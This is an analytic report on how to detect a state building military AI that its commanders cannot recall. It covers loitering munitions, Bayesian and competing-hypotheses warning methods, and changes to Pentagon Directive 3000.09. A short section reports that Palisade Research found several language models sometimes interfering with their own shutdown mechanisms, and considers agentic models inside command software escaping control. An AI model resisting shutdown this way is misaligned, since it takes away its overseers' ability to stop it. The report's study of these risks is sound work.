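# Observable indicators that a state is building shutdown-resistant AI systems

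## What it means for a state's AI system to resist shutdown

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, steer drones, sort intelligence and suggest plans to commanders. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) estimates that world military spending on AI was $4.6 billion in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, and forecasts $38.8 billion for 2028. As these systems do more of the fighting, it matters more who can stop them.

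A shutdown-resistant system is built so that at least one party that might want to stop it cannot do so in time. Timing is part of the definition because an override that works too late does not prevent the harm. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that picks a lethal target because of faulty sensors, and an operator who cannot override it before it causes casualties.

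The term "shutdown-resistant" means little unless it specifies who is trying to shut the system down. Armies have always wanted weapons that the enemy cannot disable. These differ from weapons that the state's own generals cannot disable, although the two can look much the same from outside.

### Four parties who might switch a system off

The obvious party that might try to shut down a state's AI system is an enemy, which can jam the radio link, send false navigation signals, break into the software or forge an order to stop.

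The supplier is the company or foreign government that made the system. The supplier may be able to withhold updates, revoke a licence or cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers.

Recall is an order from the state's own commanders, from the operator up to the head of government, that halts or withdraws a system already in action. A system is non-recallable if they cannot stop it once somebody has activated it.

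The last party is a treaty inspector, a foreign or international official with the right to disable a system or to check that its owner has disabled it. This party is still hypothetical. Mishra and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they had found no global agreement on military AI. Any future treaty would still have to deal with weapons that states had built before it.

A system can resist shutdown by one party and obey another. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs American autonomous weapons, calls for anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and continued monitoring so that weapons "resist interference by unauthorized parties". It also calls for clear procedures by which trained operators can deactivate a system's functions, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour. A system can meet both requirements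 by checking where an order comes from. For example, a receiver that accepts only messages with a valid code will ignore an enemy's forged order and act on the commander's.

### Two loitering munitions

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines a loitering munition as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over an area, detect a target with its sensors and crash into it. Two such munitions, one recallable and one non-recallable, could both carry their target-recognition software on board and continue an attack when the enemy jams the link to the operator. The recallable one would have a clock that ends the mission after forty minutes and a receiver that accepts a coded abort. The non-recallable one would have neither, and would fly until it found a target or ran out of fuel.

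A system's lost-link behaviour is what it is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator: return, wait, destroy itself or continue. Both munitions continue, so an observer who sees one fly on through jamming cannot tell which of the two it is. They behave differently only when the launching side tries to call off the attack.

| Who tries to stop it | Recallable munition | Non-recallable munition |
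|---|---|---|
| Enemy, by jamming or a forged order | Continues; rejects an order without the right code | Continues; has no receiver to deceive |
| Supplier, after delivery | Continues, if the software needs no licence check or outside server | Continues, on the same condition |
| Own commanders | Stops on the coded abort, or when the clock runs out | Continues until it strikes or its fuel runs out |
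| Inspector under an agreement | Can examine the clock and receiver on the ground; in flight, depends on the state's commanders | Can act only before launch |

A time limit and an abort signal serve different purposes. Jamming that cuts the operator's link may also block the abort signal, leaving only the time limit to contain the damage. But a time limit doesn't help a commander who learns five minutes after launch that the column in the target area consists of refugees. The American directive has a requirement similar to a time limit. Under it, a weapon must complete its engagement within a period and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions, or else break off or obtain further input from the operator.

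The best argument for leaving out an abort receiver is that an enemy who steals the codes can use it to call off the attack. An engineer worried only about the enemy may decide that a munition is safer with no receiver than with a good one. Leaving it out also saves money. Bode and Watts note that hardening against electronic attack can raise a loitering munition's price considerably, and a manufacturer avoids that expense on a link it never installs. A state can therefore end up with a weapon it cannot recall, even if no one set out to build one.

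Israel Aerospace Industries makes two weapons that come fairly close to the imagined pair. The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s, flies to an area the operator has chosen, searches for radar signals in pre-set frequency bands, then selects a radar and dives on it without direct supervision. The company advertises an endurance of nine hours. The later Harop has a camera and a two-way datalink, which let an operator pick the target, abort an attack and try again with the same aircraft. If the enemy turns the radar off, the Harpy can abandon its dive and go back to circling, so the enemy is also a party with a partial off switch. Later upgrades gave the Harpy a datalink too. Bode and Watts caution that public sources cannot show whether and when either weapon operates in its autonomous or its manual mode.

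Fuel limits how long a loitering munition can fly, even when no timer does. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts these weapons with mines, which can stay in place for long periods, but adds that some loitering munitions can land inert and fly again after refuelling. If a munition with a nine-hour endurance cannot be recalled, the danger lasts nine hours, but software that passes or issues military orders is not limited by fuel.

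### Autonomy is not the same as non-recallability

Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator after somebody has switched it on. This definition covers who chooses the target, but not whether anyone can interrupt the weapon. The autonomous class includes operator-supervised weapons, which choose their own targets but let a human end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An artillery shell is not autonomous, because a human picks the aim point, but nobody can call it back once it is fired.

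The shell also shows why the inability to recall a weapon is too broad a concern on its own. For centuries, armies have fired projectiles they could not recall. But a shell lands within a minute or two where somebody aimed it, while a loitering munition may spend hours over changing conditions on the ground, searching for a target that nobody has yet seen. A recall order is useful when a commander has enough time between activation and effect to learn something new. The lack of an abort function matters more as that interval lengthens and as the machine makes more decisions during it.

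It is hard to tell from public evidence whether recent weapons resist shutdown. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. Its onboard sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. This doesn't establish whether a Russian commander can call one back while the link still works. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a target after losing the data connection, but an operator had to select the target first and fly the munition until its final dive.

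The hardware also doesn't determine how a military will use it. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that what makes a weapon autonomous is partly the choice to let it act alone. Whether a weapon can be recalled also depends partly on how people choose to use it. A munition may have an abort receiver that doctrine forbids anyone to use, or that the crew switches off before launch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that one munition may move between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission.

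### Why a state might want such a system

The most ordinary motive is survival under attack. A state that expects to lose its communications or its leaders in the first hours of a war wants forces that can keep functioning without them. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe the nuclear version of this argument, which other writers have made. New weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave less time to respond to a first strike, so an automated system could help guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass launch authority to a bunker if contact with the leadership failed, is an example of a system with this purpose. Such a system has to keep working when orders stop arriving, but it doesn't have to ignore an order that does arrive, so the recallable munition would meet this need until its timer runs out.

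A state that buys its AI from others has a different fear, which is that the supplier will disable or alter the system. Mishra and colleagues observe that national security increasingly depends on the business decisions and ethical standards of a few technology firms, and that smaller states can now license models they could not afford to build. The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, over uses that included fully autonomous weapons, showed that even the richest buyer can come into conflict with its supplier. One response is to build AI domestically, as in Xi Jinping's call for "complete self-reliance". Another is vendor lock-out, a contract term or design that stops the supplier from disabling or altering what it has delivered. Both give the buyer's commanders more control, because an outside supplier can no longer interfere.

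Deterrence through commitment is the motive that leads directly to systems a state cannot recall. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car has an advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to nuclear threats. An adversary may doubt that a human leader would start a ruinous war, but the prospect of ruin does not restrain a computer unless somebody has programmed it to take that into account. They tested the idea in survey experiments in which British members of parliament and two samples of the British public read different versions of a Russian threat during a hypothetical future invasion of Estonia. All three studies found at least some evidence that automation made the nuclear threat more credible or more effective than the same explicit threat without it, though Schwartz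 and Horowitz call the evidence somewhat inconsistent.

That is modest support for the motive, but it concerns how the targets of a threat react and does not show that any government wants such a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz also concede that people would still have to design and activate the system, and that they might be able to override it, depending on how it was programmed. A secret override would suit the threatening state well, because the adversary would believe the system could not be recalled while the state could still stop it. But the commitment deters only if the adversary knows about it. A state that hides its non-recallable system takes on the danger without the deterrent effect, so commitment is an awkward explanation for secrecy.

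Protection against mutiny or a coup is the motive with the least public evidence, and the case for it rests mostly on reasoning. A ruler who doubts his officers may fear that they will refuse to fire, or seize the command post and call off the weapons. He needs a system that resists their control but remains under his. In the munition example, the weapon keeps its abort receiver, but fewer people hold the code. The president can then recall it when a colonel can't, and if the president dies with the only code, nobody can. Anyone who describes such a system as recallable or non-recallable therefore has to name the commander.

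Only one of the four motives, commitment, requires a system that no commander can stop. The other three would still allow someone to have a working recall order, although a hurried or frightened state might omit it anyway.

### Resistance that nobody designed

Resistance to shutdown can come from decisions by the state or its contractors, or from a model's own behaviour. Palisade Research, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that several leading language models sometimes interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down.

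This matters little for the two munitions, whose software recognises objects in images and does not control the abort receiver. It could matter for general-purpose models that act as agents inside command software, with access to files, networks and other programs. A state could buy such a system intending to keep control of it and discover in a crisis that it had not. The purchase documents would show nothing unusual, because nobody asked for the behaviour, though testing the model might reveal it. Signs of a deliberate state programme have to come from officials' choices and the traces those choices leave.

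### Five proposed signs and the hypothesis

Five kinds of trace are the usual candidates:

- Specifications for denied environments: purchase documents that ask for systems able to work where an enemy jams or cuts communications or satellite navigation.
- Doctrine on delegated authority: official texts that give a subordinate or a machine permission in advance to act without a fresh order.
- Edge deployment: running the AI model on the weapon, vehicle or local unit instead of in a central data centre.
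- Removed deactivation clauses: the disappearance from a rule or contract of wording that requires an ability to disengage or switch off a system.
- Secrecy about command automation: concealment of software that passes, proposes or issues military orders.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The new doctrine touches on two indicators, delegated authority and secrecy, because it describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and the Pentagon did not disclose the revision publicly. But a human monitoring such a system may well be able to stop an action the AI has started, and the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

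The hypothesis to test against all five signs is that the state is building non-recallable systems, which its own commanders cannot stop after activation. The main alternative is that the state is protecting its weapons from jamming, sabotage and unreliable suppliers, but has kept the abort code.

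## How analysts test whether a warning sign is informative

Analysts who try to foresee a surprise attack have a similar problem, because most of what a country does before a war also happens in peacetime. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, studied why the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 caught the United States unprepared. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) recounts her conclusion that Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. A signal is a piece of information that points to the coming attack, and noise is all the other reports, some irrelevant and some pointing to a different place or date. Collecting more information brings in more of both, so analysts need a way to tell them apart before the attack.

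### How rare is the sign?

Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote a classified textbook on warning in the early 1970s. In its shortened public edition, *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), she explains that American agencies began in about 1948 to draw up indicator lists of the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. The compilers drew on logic and history, Soviet military doctrine, and Soviet behaviour in recent crises. Grabo thought real behaviour especially valuable, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 led analysts to refine their lists. A list of signs of non-recallable AI has to rely mostly on logic and doctrine, because analysts have few confirmed cases to learn from.

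Grabo believed that an indicator list could not replace an analyst. Even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the listed events, and collectors observe fewer still. "The mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning," she wrote. The same caution applies to Operation RYAN, the Soviet search in the 1980s for signs of a Western nuclear attack.

Grabo judged a warning sign by how rare it is. She held that an analyst should find out how often the sign has occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war, and how likely it would be if no war were coming. Armies often move troops towards borders for exercises, but they almost never mobilise the whole nation or release nuclear weapons to field commanders unless they are preparing to fight. Grabo therefore rejected the common claim that all indicators are ambiguous.

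*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, is more pessimistic and argues that blurred lines between peace and conflict, together with sophisticated tools for deception, have made unambiguous warning a fallacy. The disagreement with Grabo is smaller than it looks, because Grabo accepted that leaders can call off an attack at the last minute and that only direct knowledge of the decision or the order would be conclusive, so a sign can be strong evidence and still leave a good deal of doubt.

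### Comparing explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a procedure for judging evidence against several explanations at once. He described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). According to Niemoczynski's *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (2025), Heuer's work remains widely influential.

An analyst using ACH, the method described in Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, first lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who hold different views, and then lists the evidence. The analyst enters both in a matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The most important property of an item is its diagnosticity, meaning how well it separates the hypotheses. The analyst removes items that fit all the hypotheses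 equally well and provisionally prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion rests on a few doubtful items and names future observations that would change it.

A small matrix for the loitering munition might look like this:

| Evidence | Non-recallable programme | Protection against enemies and suppliers, abort code kept |
|---|---|---|
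| Contract for engines | Consistent | Consistent |
| Specification for denied environments | Consistent | Consistent |
| Specification with no recall and no time limit | Consistent | Inconsistent, unless someone left them out by mistake or to save money |
| Working abort receiver on the production model | Inconsistent | Consistent |

A sign that analysts expect equally under every hypothesis does not help them choose between hypotheses, however alarming it is. Analysts would not treat the engines as a warning, since every munition of this kind needs one. The specification for denied environments gets the same two marks as the engines, so it is no more informative, even though it sounds more sinister.

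The marks are crude, however, because "consistent" covers both signs that appear in nearly every programme of a certain kind and signs that appear in half of them. To compare signs properly, an analyst has to estimate how often each one appears.

### Bayes' rule with illustrative numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

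posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the analyst sees the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has counted the world's non-recallable programmes. Suppose that 5 in every 100 military AI programmes are non-recallable and the other 95 keep a recall order. The prior probability that a programme is non-recallable is then 5%, and the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

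If 90% of non-recallable programmes and 70% of ordinary ones issue a specification for denied environments, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.29. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/19 by 1.29 gives posterior odds of about 0.068. Seeing the specification therefore raises the probability that a programme is non-recallable only slightly, from 5% to about 6.3%.

Suppose instead that the document specifies a weapon with no recall and no time limit, and that this specification appears in 60% of non-recallable programmes and 3% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is 20. The posterior odds are 20 to 19, or a probability of about 51%.

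The same results are easier to follow as counts among the 100 programmes:

| Sign | Non-recallable programmes with the sign | Ordinary programmes with the sign (false alarms) | Probability that a programme with the sign is non-recallable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification for denied environments | 4.5 of 5 | 66.5 of 95 | 6.3% |
| Specification with no recall and no time limit | 3 of 5 | About 2.9 of 95 | 51% |

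The denied-environment specification is a poor warning sign. It appears in almost every dangerous programme, but of the 71 programmes it flags, fewer than five are real cases. The specification with no recall and no time limit is more informative. It misses two of the five non-recallable programmes, but about half of the programmes it flags are real cases.

The result depends heavily on how often ordinary programmes show the sign. If hurried or thrifty engineers left out both recall and a time limit in 10% of ordinary programmes instead of 3%, there would be 9.5 false alarms, and the probability would fall from 51% to 24%. Analysts can try to estimate this rate because ordinary programmes are plentiful and some publish their requirements. The prior is harder to estimate. If only 1% of programmes were non-recallable and the false-alarm rate were still 3%, the same specification would raise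 the probability to about 17%.

Grabo was wary of such precision. She noted that statistical treatment can make poor data look better than they are, and she thought it hardly mattered whether a final figure was 75% or 65%. She valued the exercise because it made analysts examine each item and find out where they disagreed. It makes sense to use these numbers the same way. Two analysts who disagree about the 51% figure can ask whether they differ over the prior or over what ordinary engineers usually do.

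### When a sign is missing

The absence of a sign can also be evidence, sometimes stronger evidence than its presence. With the same illustrative figures, only 0.5 of the five non-recallable programmes lack a denied-environment specification, compared with 28.5 of the 95 ordinary ones. If an analyst establishes that a programme has no such specification, the probability that it is non-recallable falls from 5% to about 1.7%. The absence of a specification therefore helps to rule a programme out, even though its presence is only weak evidence that a programme is non-recallable.

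The absence of a specification is informative only if the analyst would have seen the specification had it existed. Grabo distinguished true negative indications, which are things that should have happened but did not, from a lack of information. She advised analysts not to write "we have no evidence that" something is happening when they had little chance of getting the evidence. If the relevant annex of a contract is secret, the analyst should treat whether it provides for recall as an open question.

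Unusual silence can be a warning sign. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied a Bayesian model to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. Similarly, a ministry that abruptly stops publishing its weapons specifications gives analysts more information than one that has always classified them.

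Blum and Paté-Cornell also point out that the different attacks in 1941 were relatively unlikely, but that the consequences were grave enough to have made the analysis valuable to decision makers. What a government should do depends on the consequences as well as the probability. Even a 6% chance of a non-recallable nuclear command system might justify spending money to find out more, while a 51% chance that a small drone lacks an abort receiver might not justify a diplomatic crisis.

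### Signs that share a cause

Analysts usually have more than one sign. They can multiply the signs' likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent under each hypothesis. Signs of resistance to shutdown often have a common cause, so they may not be independent.

A state that expects heavy jamming will write specifications for denied environments. It will also run the AI model on the weapon, since a munition that has lost its link cannot reach a distant data centre, and it may give local units authority to act alone. These are three of the five proposed signs, and the expectation of jamming would produce them whether or not the state kept an abort code.

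If each of the three signs appears in 90% of non-recallable programmes and 70% of ordinary ones, an analyst who multiplied their likelihood ratios would raise the probability that a programme is non-recallable from 5% to about 10%. With ten such signs, the analyst would reach 39%. But if all ten always appear together because they follow from the fear of jamming, nine of them add nothing, and the correct probability is 6.3%, the same as for one sign.

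To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to assess each new sign only among programmes that already show the earlier ones. Suppose a programme has a denied-environment specification and the new sign is edge deployment. The analyst compares how common edge deployment is among non-recallable programmes with that specification and among ordinary programmes with it. If every programme in both groups uses edge deployment, its likelihood ratio is 1, and observing it doesn't change the odds.

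Multiplying the rates of separate signs can also make evidence look too weak. Suppose that 20% of ordinary munitions have no abort receiver and 30% have no time limit. If the two omissions were independent, 6% of ordinary munitions would lack both. But an engineer who leaves out the receiver has a good reason to keep the timer, so the true share might be only 3%. Finding both omissions is then stronger evidence than the multiplied figure suggests, and analysts should assess the combination as a single sign.

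Repetition is a simpler form of the same problem. Grabo describes how analysts in a crisis receive many situation reports that repeat raw data from 48 hours earlier. Similarly, five articles about one leaked tender are one piece of evidence. The model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* allows for independent or correlated signals, but an analyst still has to work out which they are by tracing each report to its origin.

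### A state that knows the list

The calculation so far assumes that the state behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But once a list of signs is public, the state can read it and may hide signs that would expose its programme, or stage signs of a programme it does not have.

Hiding or staging a sign can make it much less informative. In the earlier example, the specification with no recall and no time limit had a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose that states with non-recallable programmes learn to keep this specification out of their documents, so that it appears in 6% of those programmes instead of 60%. The ratio falls to 2, and seeing the sign raises the probability only from 5% to 9.5%. Its absence means almost nothing, since nearly every programme lacks it. The ratio would also fall to 2 if 30% of ordinary programmes, instead of 3%, displayed the sign to frighten an adversary.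 A state has a motive to stage the sign if it wants the deterrent effect described by Schwartz and Horowitz but also wants to keep a secret override.

Grabo's chapter on deception draws on Barton Whaley's work on historical cases of military surprise. Whaley found that deceivers almost always succeeded, even against victims who were skilled deceivers themselves. Old tricks kept working because success depended more on the choice of false signals than on the channel that carried them. Deceivers aimed to offer a plausible but wrong explanation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Surprise, Deception, Denial and Warning* (2013) similarly treats deception as essentially psychological, because it exploits the perceptions people use to fill gaps in their knowledge.

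Grabo describes a method called cover, in which a state gives a harmless explanation for activity it cannot hide. In July and August 1968 the Soviet Union announced several military exercises in its western regions and in Eastern Europe to explain the movement of troops who were assembling to invade Czechoslovakia. None of the exercises was genuine. Protection against jamming would be excellent cover for a non-recallable weapon, especially since the explanation would be partly true.

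Genuine documents can also mislead. On 5 November 1941 the Japanese Navy issued a war plan with accurate details of its coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia. The plan left out Pearl Harbor because the navy gave that part of the order only orally. An analyst who obtained the plan would have wrongly concluded that Pearl Harbor was not a target. Similarly, a genuine contract that includes an abort receiver does not rule out a later instruction to disconnect it.

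Grabo was more hopeful about large operations. She thought that no country could prepare a major attack in total secrecy, because it has to move too many troops and supplies. Her argument doesn't apply well to software, because a state can delete an abort function without moving any troops, and only a few engineers need to know. Even troop movements can stay largely secret. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of soldiers and the equipment for whole missile regiments to Cuba, and no rumour of the movement inside the Soviet Union reached the West. American analysts noticed that something was happening only because the force had to travel by ship.

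Her advice was to study past deceptions, to expect deception when the stakes are high, and to be suspicious when a country's soothing words do not match its military preparations. Analysts can take this too far. If they count an abort receiver as proof of restraint, but as a trick whenever they dislike the country, no evidence could change their minds. They do better to add "an ordinary programme that is staging signs" and "a non-recallable programme that is hiding them" to the list of hypotheses, and to ask how much money and risk each would involve for the state. Changing a sentence in a published document is cheap, but fitting thousands of weapons with a receiver that does not work is expensive and risks discovery if the enemy captures one.

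### Experiments on structured methods

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) should guard against some of these errors, because the analyst has to consider rival explanations and discard evidence that fits all of them. However, experiments have found little evidence that it works.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day course in ACH and told them to use it, while the other half worked as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. Each analyst received the tribes' shares of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), twelve facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and the percentage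 of each tribe that shared each characteristic. The correct answer under Bayes' rule was the Conda tribe, which had a 46% probability of being the man's tribe.

Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have produced 25%. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit from training, but the result offers no evidence of a large one.

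The training changed how people worked. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how well the evidence separated the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained. Fifteen of the trained analysts and one of the untrained checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed. But only three of the trained analysts (12%) used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained (52%). ACH has no step for these base rates, which play the same role as the 5% prior in the munition example.

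The published percentages imply that an analyst who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but ignored the population shares would have narrowly favoured the Acanda, the smallest tribe, even though its true probability was only 8%. Analysts searching for a rare kind of weapons programme can easily make the same error if they ignore how rare such programmes are.

The trained analysts also found the method hard to follow. They were supposed to rank the tribes by the evidence against them and ignore evidence in favour, but only five did so. Most added up both kinds, which was arguably wiser because it discarded less information. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, while all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check were consistent. Of the 68 future observations the trained group suggested as possible tests of their conclusions, 27 could have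 confirmed or contradicted the conclusion, depending on the circumstances.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined probability judgments from the same experiment. The ACH group was marginally less accurate, and its probabilities were less coherent (they broke the rules of probability more often). Because these were the same 50 people, the result is not independent confirmation. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, ran a separate test with evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. They found no support for the claim that ACH improves probability judgments, and the ACH group weighted evidence in ways that did not reflect its diagnostic value.

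An older, smaller experiment produced more favourable results for ACH. Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people in 2008 and found that the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants with no experience of analysis. Experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with.

Defenders of structured methods reply that accuracy on a solitary exercise is the wrong measure. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, say the methods also aim to improve teamwork and document the reasoning behind a judgment. Heuer argued that a shared matrix shows colleagues where they differ and makes disputes less personal. Those aims are reasonable, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence that ACH achieves them. In one earlier study, confirmation bias persisted in every group even though all of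 them used a collaborative version of ACH. The matrix is also a doubtful record of analysts' reasoning, because a third of the trained analysts reached a conclusion that differed from it.

Defenders can also object that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that ACH should do better on a tidy problem than on a murky one, so its failure on the tidy one suggests it would also do poorly on real ones. That argument is more persuasive for the steps that weigh evidence than for the first step, generating hypotheses, because the experimenters supplied all four tribes in advance. Heuer warns that people are poor at generating hypotheses, and an analyst looking at a munition with no abort receiver could easily overlook the possibility that the manufacturer left it out to save money. The experiment did not test whether ACH helps analysts think of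 such explanations.

The results favour a checklist that asks how diagnostic each sign is, which training did lead people to do, and adds the base rate that ACH leaves out. Each entry would need estimates of how likely the sign is to appear in a non-recallable programme and in an ordinary one, with a note of which other signs share its cause. Analysts should write these estimates down before they examine a particular country. Grabo reported the objection that analysts who are uncomfortable with how high the odds have risen will lower the likelihood ratios until the answer looks right.

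## Official texts: deactivation clauses and delegated authority

Two of the five proposed signs, removed deactivation clauses and doctrine on delegated authority, come from official documents. These are the easiest evidence to obtain, since anyone can download a published directive. They are also easy to change, and a rule that requires an off switch does not prove that any weapon has one. They are most useful when compared over time, because officials who rewrite a rule have to decide which of the old words to keep. Most of the material is American, because the United States publishes more of its rules than China or Russia does.

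### Comparing two versions of a directive

The Pentagon published two versions of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and January 2023. To compare them, an analyst lists every clause in the 2012 text that helps someone stop a weapon, then looks for a counterpart in the 2023 text, which may be in a different place or worded differently. For each pair, the analyst notes who has to act, at what stage, and with what exceptions. If a clause has no counterpart, the analyst checks other rules still in force and any explanation officials have given.

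The main differences between the Department of Defense text of 2012 and its successor are these:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect on the ability to stop a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's controls | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Same | None |
| Limits on an engagement | Time; the weapon must otherwise break off or ask an operator | Time, area and other constraints; same duty | Stronger |
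| AI that shows unintended behaviour | No separate clause | Ability to disengage or deactivate it | Stronger |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No separate clause, but weapons with an autonomous mode generally need senior review | Partly survives in another form |
| People beside the weapon | A condition for some weapons to skip senior review | No longer a condition | Weaker |

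The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has more deactivation wording than the 2012 version. It adds the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense had adopted in February 2020. The requirement to be able to disengage or deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour comes from the principle called "governable". Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. His clause-by-clause commentary on the new version, *Noteworthy* (2023), concludes that the added geographic limit rules out autonomous weapons with no bounds in time and space.

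The lost-communications clause shows why a word search is not enough. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, from choosing new targets themselves if they were on uncrewed platforms and lost their communications link. The 2023 version omits this clause. Scharre does not comment on the omission, which could look like permission for a weapon to choose its own targets once jamming starts.

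In its 2023 text, the Pentagon dropped the explicit duty to design semi-autonomous weapons for a lost link, but kept most of its effect. The old clause was a condition for skipping senior review, the approval that three top officials must give before development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon skips that review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing the link has such a mode, so it still needs approval unless another exemption applies. The old clause did not require recall, because it let a cut-off weapon continue towards a target that an operator had already chosen.

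Another change may matter more, but an analyst who searched only for the word "deactivate" would miss it because it did not alter the deactivation wording. The 2012 exemptions from senior review covered supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles. Scharre explains that these weapons had to be in the same place as people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The 2023 exemptions also cover distant weapons that defend a base through a network, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An operator must still be able to intervene, but may now have to do so over a link that an enemy can jam.

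Officials have explained some of the deletions. Human Rights Watch found that the Pentagon had removed several references to "control", including one to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official said at a briefing for civil society that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that focusing on human judgment was cleaner. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" is the better word because it covers the physical act of preventing harm as well as the decision.

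The deleted phrase concerned outsiders, and the 2023 text still requires designers to guard against their interference. But several passages in the 2012 text mentioned "loss of control of the system" without naming outsiders, and that wording could also describe a commander who can no longer stop a weapon. The closest equivalent in the 2023 text is a general duty to limit failures, a broader and vaguer term that includes communications degradation and software errors.

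Other wording changes mean little or nothing. "Shall" became "will" throughout, but the Pentagon's style guide forbids "shall", so the change doesn't indicate a weaker requirement. Measures that once had to "ensure" safe performance now have to provide "sufficient confidence" in it. Scharre and Human Rights Watch both consider this softer, but it applies to the whole testing process, not specifically to the ability to stop a weapon.

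### What the deactivation wording leaves out

Even the 2023 directive does not require every weapon to be recallable. Its "governable" principle covers systems that show unintended behaviour. Suppose a government signs a ceasefire ten minutes after its forces launch a loitering munition. The munition is behaving as its designers intended, so on a literal reading the principle does not require anyone to be able to stop it. The clause on deactivation procedures concerns the operator's controls, but does not require them to reach a weapon in flight. The weapon itself must break off an engagement when it cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended.

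Operator-supervised weapons, which let a human end an engagement, come closest to meeting a recall requirement, but the Pentagon does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

The directive also excludes mines, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so it may not cover software that passes on or proposes orders. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that view, its deactivation rules would apply to part of its command automation. That would be stronger evidence against a non-recallable programme than another general promise of human oversight.

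The deputy secretary of defense may waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre points out that under the 2012 text the officials involved had to request a waiver together, whereas since 2023 any one of them may do so. A waiver removes the step at which senior officials verify, before fielding, that deactivation procedures exist, although the procedures themselves are still required.

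Outsiders cannot easily tell how often anyone has applied these rules. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required senior review, and an official who declined in January 2023 to discuss individual weapons. A published clause is therefore much weaker evidence of what the Pentagon's contractors build than of what the Pentagon requires.

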